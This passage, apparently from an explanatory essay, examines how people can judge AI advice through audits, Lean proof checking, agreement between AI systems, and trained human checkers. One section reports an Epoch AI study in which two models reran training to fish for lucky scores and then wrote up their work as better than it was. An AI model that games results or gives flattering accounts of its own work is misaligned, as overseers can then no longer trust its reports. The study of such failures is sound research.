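Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ is the new one. The 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed, and the 0.842 gives her an 80% chance of noticing a rise from p₀ to p₁. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% level with 80% power.

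A checker who makes no mistakes and reads a random sample of answers can use the error rates directly. With error rates of 0.02 and 0.05, the numerator is about 0.171 and the denominator is 0.0009, so she needs about 190 answers. At 50 answers a week, the pharmacist in Alder could read them in four weeks.

Now suppose nobody can judge the answers, so the town counts recoveries instead. Say that 90% of patients recover after right advice and 80% after wrong advice. If the share of the AI's advice that is wrong rises from 2% to 5%, the recovery rate falls only from 89.8% to 89.5%. The town would need about 63,500 cases to detect that fall, which would take 24 years at 50 cases a week.

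The number of cases is so large mainly because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The gap in recovery is a tenth of the gap in error rates, which alone makes the number a hundred times as large. The rest of the increase comes from patients who fail to recover for reasons unrelated to the advice.

Both figures assume that the tester already knows the old rate exactly, that the cases are independent and randomly chosen, and that she runs the test once, at the end. The figure of 190 also assumes a checker who catches every error and never marks a right answer wrong. The figure of 63,500 also assumes that every patient follows the advice, that the town records every outcome, and that nothing else that affects recovery changes. If the town also had to measure the old recovery rate, it would need about 127,500 patients before the change and as many after it.

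The hardest of these conditions to meet is that nothing else changes. A bad flu season or a slightly older population could easily lower recovery by 0.3 points. Collecting more cases would measure the fall more precisely but would not show what caused it.

Individual patients can learn even less. If 1,000 patients consult the AI and it is wrong 2% of the time, about 102 fail to recover. Of these, 98 got right advice and four got wrong advice, and two of those four would have failed to recover anyway. A patient who blames the AI for her failed treatment is therefore almost always mistaken. Sixteen of the 20 patients who got wrong advice recover, and they may well recommend the AI to their friends.

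People can learn much more from results when mistakes do obvious harm. If only 10% of patients recovered after wrong advice, the town would need about 1,160 cases instead of 63,500. It would also help if patients rarely failed to recover for other reasons. If everybody recovered after right advice and 90% after wrong advice, about 2,000 cases would be enough, although the gap in recovery rates would still be ten points. An AI that identifies wild mushrooms comes closer to meeting these conditions than one that recommends painkillers.

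### Late results and missing comparisons

Some results come too late to guide trust in the AI that gave the advice. Suppose Alder's AI recommends a new drug that damages the kidneys after eight years. By the time anyone notices, the company will probably have replaced the model several times. People will have learned that the drug is harmful, but little about whether to trust the AI they are using now.

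Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers, but if everybody in Alder follows the same AI, the town has no comparison group. It could create one by lottery, giving half the patients the AI's advice and the other half the advice in a published guideline. Running a lottery takes no medical knowledge, and the flu season wouldn't bias the comparison because it would affect both halves equally. But the patients would have to agree, and somebody would have to keep the guideline up to date. At the recovery rates above, telling an AI that is wrong 5% of the time from a guideline that is wrong 2% of the time would take about 127,500 patients in each half.

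Warnings are credence goods, because someone who obeys one rarely learns whether she needed it. The town could look at people who ignored a warning, but they may have been younger or healthier than those who obeyed.

Policy advice may give people only one case to learn from. Suppose the AI advises Alder's council to close the high street to cars, and the shops' takings rise by 4% the next year. The closure may have caused the rise, but so may a warm summer or the loss of a nearby shopping center. The council can't rerun the year with cars allowed. It can compare Alder with similar towns that kept their high streets open to cars, but people who dislike the closure will dispute which towns are similar, and it might take an expert to settle that.

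Other advice has no result that could prove it right. If the council asks whether to pay for a hospice or a school, it can later find out how many patients or pupils the building served, but not whether it chose the better use of the money. Even with the crash figures, Waymo says its comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. Two people who accept every number in it could still disagree about whether to allow the cars, and a traffic engineer couldn't settle that either. A good record can warrant trust in an AI's forecast of what each choice would lead to, but people still have to decide which outcome they prefer.

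### How a proof checker works

With a proof checker such as Lean, people can confirm a mathematical result without waiting for its consequences or following the argument. The author writes the definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first defines an even number as twice some whole number, and then states the theorem. In the proof, the two even numbers are 2k and 2m, and their sum is 2(k + m), which is again twice a whole number. Lean's kernel, which does the final checking, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems already proved. If the author had written 2(k + m + 1) by mistake, the kernel would have rejected the step.

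It doesn't matter who wrote the proof. An AI may have tried a thousand wrong proofs before it found a right one, but the kernel rejects the wrong ones. If an update made the AI worse at mathematics, it would produce fewer accepted proofs, but people could still trust them. A proof checker therefore provides an outside check faster than any pharmacist could, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat it.

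In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The proof follows the argument in a 1995 account of the work of Wiles and Richard Taylor, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

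Buzzard had been leading a project at Imperial College London to write a proof of the same theorem in Lean, so Anthropic asked him to look at Claude's. He describes the check in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His own machine soon ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code pass. Anthropic then gave him access to a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code passed. He concluded that the proof assumes only the axioms of mathematics. Others can repeat his check without reading the 13 million lines of code.

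Axiom Math, an AI company, did the same in October 2026 for a much longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification lists them all: several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directing dozens of AI agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

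The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom also lists 34 noteworthy places where it had to depart from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it another way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

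Mathematicians had trusted the classification for years, much as the physicists in Hardwig's example trusted their colleagues' numbers. They were right about the result but wrong about some of the reasons for it. In one respect, someone who knows no group theory now has better evidence for the theorem than the specialists had before October 2026.

### What still needs a person

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what people intended. Buzzard uses a short piece of Lean code to show how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. The code states that for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of 3 or more, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

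People would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that leaves the statement true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author writes that for any positive a, b and c there is *some* n greater than 2 for which the equation fails, when Fermat's theorem is about *every* such n. The weaker claim takes a few lines to prove and is almost worthless, but Lean would accept the proof, so somebody has to read the statement and notice the wrong word.

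A person who remembers powers from school could check the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem after learning a little notation. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check because its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. In November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

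He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. But a definition that was too loose could go unnoticed, because it would let extra groups onto the list and make it easier to prove that nothing was missing. Someone who knows the sporadic groups has to read the definitions to rule that out.

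Human experts have already done some of this reading, since many statements in Lean rest on Mathlib, a library of mathematics they have checked. Their work stays useful longer than a pharmacist's notes, because the definition of a prime number doesn't go out of date. But Mathlib doesn't cover everything. One recent attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new code.

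People also have to know which theorem the computer has checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of those cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more than this, but a reader who saw that a paper had Lean code could easily assume that the computer had checked its headline result. The check is still well worth having. OpenAI had to retract three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

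A written proof may be wrong even when a machine-checked proof of the same theorem is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the proof even though the original argument was wrong.

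Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. For example, one estimate in the written paper is stronger than its closest counterpart in the Lean code. They say the Lean code doesn't establish that the written proof is right, though they don't claim it is wrong. The difference doesn't matter to somebody who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a student who wants to learn why it is true will read the written version, which the computer hasn't checked.

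Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical texts faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case, so no program can translate every text correctly either. But the result concerns the general problem, and a careful person can still translate one short theorem.

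Relying on a machine-checked proof also requires some trust in the software. For instance, an author can leave a gap in a Lean proof with the keyword "sorry", and a user has to run a separate command to find out whether the theorem depends on such a gap. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading code and describes a strict procedure for handling them. A person writes the theorem's statement on a trusted computer. A tool called comparator then builds the AI's proof in a sealed-off environment, runs it through the kernel, and checks that it proves exactly that statement. Someone who doesn't understand the theorem could run the tool by following instructions.

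The kernel could still contain a bug that lets through a proof of something false. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes how work on a second checker uncovered such a bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed, and Buzzard mentions another from 2026. Running a proof through two independently written checkers would make an undetected bug less likely to matter. For a society without experts, a wrong formal statement is the larger worry. A few programmers could maintain a checker for everyone, but each new area of mathematics needs people who can tell whether its definitions are right.

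Formal proof can do less for the woman on warfarin, because it only shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. Lean could check that she should avoid ibuprofen, given three premises: she takes warfarin, taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and she should avoid whatever raises that risk. It couldn't confirm that the drugs have this effect, which researchers had to learn from patients. Programmers could also prove that a hospital's dispensing machine will never release two drugs that appear together on a list of dangerous pairs, but a pharmacist would still have to decide which pairs belong on the list.

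## Whether agreement between AI systems is evidence that they are right

If the woman with the sore knee can't wait for results or use a proof checker, she could still ask two AIs from different companies whether she may take ibuprofen. If both say no, she would probably feel much surer than if she had asked only one. She would be right to, provided the AIs' errors were independent, meaning that if one was wrong on a question, the other was no more likely to be wrong on it too.

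### Two AIs with a shared error

Suppose two AIs are each wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions about drugs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of questions, and both are right on 90.25%. An answer they agree on is therefore wrong about once in 360 times, compared with once in 20 for an answer from a single AI. Agreement would be strong evidence, and the woman could use it without knowing any pharmacology.

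Now suppose both AIs learned from the same flawed articles. Each is still wrong 5% of the time, but both are wrong on the same 4% of questions, and each is wrong alone on another 1%. They agree on 98% of questions, and about 4.1% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Asking a second AI has reduced the woman's risk of believing a wrong answer only from 5% to 4.1%.

An observer who saw only the answers could easily be misled. The AIs disagree on 2% of questions. If two AIs have the same error rate, e, and make errors independently, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so:

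disagreement rate = 2e(1 − e)

If two AIs disagree on 2% of questions, an observer who assumes their errors are independent will estimate that each is wrong about 1% of the time, a fifth of the true rate. The observer will also expect both AIs to be wrong on one question in 10,000, when they are both wrong on 400.

Trust based on agreement doesn't respond to changes in shared error either. If both companies trained on more misleading articles and the shared errors rose from 4% to 8%, the AIs would still disagree on 2% of questions. If the companies fixed each AI's individual errors but not the shared ones, the AIs would never disagree, and the observer would conclude that they were perfect. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, assumes that progress in AI tends to remove individual errors faster than shared ones.

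### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how often each of several observers is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. The user starts by guessing the answers, for instance by majority vote, and counts how often each observer disagrees with the guesses. She then revises the guesses, giving more weight to observers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

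With three sources and yes-or-no questions, a simple version of the idea works by hand. Suppose AIs A and B disagree on 14% of questions, A and C on 23%, and B and C on 26%. For each pair, let q be 1 minus twice the disagreement rate, which gives 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. If the AIs err independently, and equally often whether the right answer is yes or no, A's error rate, a, follows from:

(1 − 2a)² = q(AB) × q(AC) / q(BC) = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81

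So 1 − 2a is 0.9, which means A is wrong 5% of the time. The same calculation gives error rates of 10% for B and 20% for C. The user also has to assume that the AIs are usually right, because they would disagree just as often if their error rates were 95%, 90% and 80%.

The errors must be independent given the truth. Among questions whose right answer is yes, system A must be no more likely to be wrong when system B is wrong than when B is right. Their answers will still be alike, because both systems are mostly right.

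Suppose a third AI joins the two that share errors. It is wrong on the same 4% of questions as they are, and it alone is wrong on another 1%. Every pair now disagrees on 2% of questions, and the formula again gives each AI an error rate of about 1%. Adding Alder's pharmacist could make the result more misleading. If she is always right, she disagrees with all three AIs on the 4%, and they outvote her. Someone using Dawid and Skene's method would conclude that the AIs were wrong on about 1% of questions and the pharmacist on about 4%.

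Estimates that assume independence sometimes give impossible results, such as an error rate below zero. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) proposes using such results as an alarm, because they show that the assumption was wrong. But the alarm wouldn't go off here, since an error rate of 1% is possible.

No calculation could find the shared errors from the answers alone, because on the 4% of questions where every AI is wrong, the table of answers looks the same as it would if every AI were right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about AI judges that give scores. Without an outside anchor or further assumptions, neither their scores nor their disagreements can reveal an error they all share.

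Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking extra questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 both also accept the true claim. Without the answers, an observer can be sure of those 6 shared errors but can't detect the other 4.

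In tests of 15 models, such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the errors the models shared. But the check finds almost no errors when models answer consistently. For example, two AIs would pass if both wrongly said that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and denied that it is dangerous.

### How much models' errors overlap

How misleading agreement is in practice depends on how often real AIs are wrong together. Researchers often measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when two AIs are wrong on exactly the same questions. If the AIs' error rates are p₁ and p₂, then:

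share of questions both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example of the two AIs that are each wrong 5% of the time, ρ is about 0.79.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models answering another 14,042 questions, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

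If two models both answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, they must give the same answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes a test in which four models answered 3,000 such questions about the features of 300 writing systems. On 172 questions (5.7%), all four gave the same answer, and it contradicted a reference database. Without the database, those answers would have looked as reliable as any others.

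Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the old idea, due to the Marquis de Condorcet, that a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, as long as each is right more often than not. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli worked out how many independent judges the panel was worth with a standard formula, in which k is the number of judges:

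effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of the pairs, and a plain majority vote was right on 72.0%.

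The majority was still right more often when the models were unanimous (90.9% of the time) than when they weren't (63.1%). People also share errors, but Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent judges. The 100 people often disagreed about what a sentence implied, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable readings.

Averaging many AIs' scores can make a shared error harder to suspect, because the average can become much steadier without becoming much more accurate. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that if twelve AI evaluators have biases with a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, while random variation in the average falls to 29% of a single evaluator's.

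Comparing AIs two at a time can also mislead about how often a whole panel is wrong together. Suppose three AIs answer four questions. In one case, each pair of AIs is wrong together on a different question, and none is wrong on the fourth. In another, all three are wrong on the first question, and each is wrong alone on a different one of the other three. Either way, every AI is wrong on two questions and every pair is wrong together on one, but only in the second case do all three get the same question wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that, in general, correlations between pairs don't determine how often everyone is wrong.

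In Chen's study, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. In a smaller comparison with 79 science questions, every model failed on the same 10 when it had to write its own answer. When the models could choose from a list, where a guess is sometimes right, at least one model answered each question correctly. But models can give different wrong answers to the same open-ended question, so some of these shared failures would have shown up as disagreement.

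The overlap may arise because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that much of the correlation disappears, and some of it turns slightly negative, once a statistical model allows for differences in difficulty. But that model estimates difficulty from the AIs' own answers, so a question they all get wrong counts as hard even if a pharmacist would find it easy. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main set.

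The cause makes little difference to the woman on warfarin unless she can tell which questions are hard. In forecasting, AIs can be wrong together without having learned the same falsehood, because all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that on 568 forecasting questions, errors by models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

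A faulty answer key can also make models look wrong together when they are right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this with 15 small models that estimated quantities. Its audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

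### Whether overlap grows as models improve

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, has the most direct evidence on this. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so better models agree more even if their errors have nothing in common. Goel and colleagues corrected for this by measuring overlap as:

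(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Overlap rose with accuracy on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. It was only slightly greater on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers couldn't say what caused the trend.

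They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. One Qwen judge scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

Newer models' errors may overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better, in 400 cases with a known right choice. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Five smaller open-weight models were right only 66% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.20. Each of the three leading models was wrong in only about 32 cases, so the correlation between their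 errors could plausibly be from 0.42 to 0.68.

With these figures, the formula for shared errors implies that two of the weaker judges would both be wrong in about 16% of cases, and two of the stronger ones in about 5%. The stronger judges make fewer mistakes, both individually and together, but a second AI is less likely to catch the mistakes they do make. When one judge is wrong, the chance that another is wrong too is about 47% for the weaker judges and about 60% for the stronger ones.

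The pattern held only partly in a second set of cases, about the safety of answers. The errors of three Gemini models overlapped hardly more than those of the weaker models, although the errors of the three models from different companies again overlapped strongly. Together, the studies suggest that better models share a larger proportion of their errors, even when they share fewer errors in total.

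### When an AI checks itself

Asking one AI the same question many times is easier than asking several AIs. Language models' answers are usually somewhat random, so an AI that is unsure may answer differently each time. Taking its most common answer can remove random mistakes.

Comparing a model's answers with each other can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on human-AI collaboration, that self-checking measures a model's internal state, not whether its answer matches the world. If a model learned an error in training, every sample will contain it. The studies they cite on how badly models correct themselves are mostly from 2023 to 2025, and newer models may do better. But their main argument doesn't depend on those studies, because even a very good model will pass its own check if it relies on the same false belief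 to answer and to check.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model's consistent answers are wrong. In one part of the study, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. It gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, but 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Across all the questions, its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, so its consistent answers were only slightly more reliable. Consistency was a better sign of accuracy for a smaller model that reasoned step by step, though 28% of that model's consistent answers were still wrong. A brief check of three Claude models also found confident errors, some of them the same as GPT's.

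A model could instead rate how hard each question is, so that people know which answers to check. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models made more errors on items they rated as harder, but the link was weak. They rated almost all items as easy, and one model used only the two lowest difficulty levels for all 250 items.

An AI's report on its own work can also mislead when the AI has reason to know better. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study published in October by the research group Epoch AI, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a new method for training AI. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. The researchers compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.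 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. Each model had repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would score well by chance. Fable 5 wrote while working that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the models' methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

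Anyone who read only the write-ups might have taken them as two separate signs that AI could now make such discoveries. The comparison with the human method showed how little the models had achieved, and people who read the models' working found the repeated runs. This was a single task that tested the models as researchers rather than as reviewers. An AI critic with access to the same working might also have caught the problem.

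### What would restore independence

To find errors that two AIs share, someone has to check answers on which they agree. A town with two AIs might ask its pharmacist to look only at the questions on which they disagree. In the example, she would correct the 2% of questions on which only one AI is wrong, but never see the 4% on which both are wrong.

If two AIs fail on different questions, their user has fewer shared errors to find, but buying them from different companies may not be enough to achieve this. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet with one method of reading the models' internal activity, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another method, pairs from different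 families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

Mixing strong models with weaker ones had a larger effect. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. A panel of six leading models was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised this to 3.8. Greater independence did not always make the majority more accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, but it did better on the questions about safety, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

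Training one AI on different observations, such as hospital records instead of journals, could make its errors more independent of another AI's. But doctors read the journals too. If the journals had led them to avoid giving ibuprofen to patients on warfarin, the records would contain few cases of the combination, and the AI could learn little about it.

A physical measurement, such as a patient's clotting time, doesn't depend on what anyone has written, but someone still has to choose the right measurement. The usual blood test for patients on warfarin doesn't detect the way ibuprofen impairs clotting, so a town that relied on it could wrongly conclude that the two drugs were safe together.

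Where measurement is slow or dangerous, a few human answers can be used to check the AIs. Suppose the pharmacist checks 100 random answers on which the two AIs agree. If she notices every error in the sample, she has about a 98% chance of finding at least one, since 4.1% of such answers are wrong. If the observer who assumed independence were right, her chance would be about 1%, so a single error would be strong evidence against his estimate. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted answers to estimate how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share.

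The people who supply these answers must reach them without the AIs, or the anchor will contain the same errors. The answers should also come from the field in question. Gorbett and colleagues used claims that people had labeled true or false to train a detector to pick out the false claims among those that two models both accepted. Given one false claim and one true claim from a familiar set of questions, the detector ranked the false one as more suspicious up to 82% of the time. On unfamiliar sets, this fell to between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. So if the AIs' shared errors are about drugs, answers from historians or mathematicians would be a poor substitute for a pharmacist's.

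## How many human checkers are enough, and who would keep them

Auditing an AI that serves a whole country takes little more reading than auditing one that serves a village. To notice a rise in errors from 2% to 5%, a checker who never misjudges an answer needs to read about 160 randomly chosen answers if the AI gives only 1,000 in all, and about 190 if it gives a billion. Four pharmacists with that accuracy, each reading 50 answers a week, could monitor drug advice for everyone, with an 80% chance of noticing such a rise from a single week's reading.

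### What raises the number

Real checkers miss some errors. If a pharmacist notices only 30% of them, the share of answers she flags rises from 0.6% to 1.5% when the true error rate rises from 2% to 5%, and she needs to check about 650 answers to notice the change. If she also wrongly flags one right answer in 100, she needs to check about 1,490. At the 2% error rate, her wrong flags would outnumber her correct ones because almost all the answers are right.

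These figures assume her detection rate stays the same. The town can estimate that rate by planting known errors, but not very precisely. If she catches 30 of 100 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 22% to 40%. If she then flags 1.5% of the AI's answers with no false alarms, the AI's true error rate could be from about 3.8% to 6.8%.

Fields also divide into specialties, and an expert on heart drugs may be a poor judge of advice about epilepsy. Suppose a country divides drug advice into 40 specialties and audits each one every month, with checkers who notice 30% of errors. The checkers would have to read 26,000 answers a month, which would take about 120 people reading 50 answers a week each. But if each audit has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the country will get an average of two false alarms a month, and people will learn to ignore the warnings. Cutting the risk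 to one in 1,000 would reduce this to about one false alarm every two years, but each audit would then take about 1,435 answers, and the country would need about 265 checkers.

Rare but grave errors are harder to catch. If the AI gives potentially fatal advice once in 10,000 answers, a perfect checker needs to read about 30,000 random answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A checker who notices 30% of such errors needs to read about 100,000. As the AI answers more questions, the audit can stay the same size, but more people are at risk. At this error rate, an AI that answers a billion questions a year would give potentially fatal advice 100,000 times.

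Checkers can review fewer answers if they focus on the questions where serious errors are most likely. If all the fatal errors concern a few dangerous drugs that make up 1% of questions, a perfect checker who samples only those questions needs to check about 300 answers, and one who notices 30% of errors needs to check about 1,000. But somebody has to know which drugs are dangerous, and this method would miss a danger nobody thought of.

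No sample is large enough to reveal a mistake that all the checkers share with the AI. If all 265 learned from the AI that a certain herbal remedy is safe with warfarin, they will approve that advice every time. One pharmacist who learned the subject from patients and older textbooks might be more useful here than all 265.

Even 265 checkers could not sustain themselves as a profession. If each works for 40 years, the country would need to train fewer than seven a year, and each specialty would get a recruit about once every six years. No university could run a course for so few students. The recruits would also need teachers, patients to learn from, and researchers to find out what new drugs do, so an audit that may need only a few hundred people still depends on a much larger community of experts.

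### Who would pay

At £80,000 each, 265 checkers would cost about £21 million a year, or 35p for each person in a country of 60 million. This is cheap, but the country may still not pay it, for the same reason that each of the 100 clinics waited for another to hire a checker. Once somebody publishes a warning that an AI has become worse, everyone can use the warning, whether or not they helped pay for it. Checkers could try to sell their findings only to subscribers, but one subscriber could repeat the warning to everyone else.

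Without a shared audit, users have to check AI output themselves. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work they do when an AI doesn't fit their language, equipment or circumstances. About a third of those whose answers could be classified had trouble with unreliable or locally irrelevant information. In that group, 91.5% said they verified the AI's output, compared with 80.8% of the others. Some respondents also described slow connections and expensive mobile data, which make it harder to look anything up.

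Oyemike and colleagues argue that a fair assessment of AI should count this burden on users. They did not measure how much time or money people spent, and their survey doesn't test whether markets supply too few checkers. But it suggests why the burden of having too few could go unnoticed, since no company records it in its accounts. If 10,000 people each spend five minutes looking up the same drug interaction, they spend more than 800 hours in total. A pharmacist might settle the question in an hour, probably with a better answer.

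An AI company with a reliable product has a reason to pay for an audit that shows customers it is reliable, but it also has a reason to hire lenient auditors. Insurers would be stricter about errors that lead to claims, but they would have little interest in a needless warning that only leaves a patient with a night of knee pain. A government could instead charge AI companies a fee, about 2p an answer if they gave a billion answers about drugs a year, and choose the checkers itself. The companies then couldn't pick lenient auditors, though they could still lobby for a smaller budget.

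### What pilots do to keep their skills

Paying for audits does not by itself produce people who can do them. A health service could create protected training posts in which junior pharmacists work through real cases, even though an AI would do so faster. The service would then be paying for learning that hospitals used to get as a by-product of the work. The trainees would need supervised tests without AI. They would also need the prospect of a job, or few good students would apply.

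Once trained, checkers have to stay in practice. Aviation has faced this problem for years because autopilots do most of the flying, but pilots have to take over when something goes wrong. In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It asked airlines to encourage flying by hand.

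The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) is more detailed, recommending that airlines teach manual flight as the foundation of a pilot's other technical skills and test it in every course. It also recommends that they encourage pilots to practice on ordinary flights, at least periodically flying the whole departure and arrival by hand. The captain decides when this is safe, considering factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number.

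Studies disagree about how much practice pilots need. The Flight Safety Foundation describes one in which Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane well, even if they said they rarely practiced. They did worse at mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display.

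*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) gives practice a larger role. In this study, 126 randomly selected pilots flew a landing approach by hand, using only basic instrument readings. According to a paper for ICAO, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the amount of daily practice directly influenced the pilots' manual skill. But the pilots also flew different kinds of aircraft, so practice may not explain all of the difference in their skill. Fine control could also have declined too little for a study of 16 pilots to detect.

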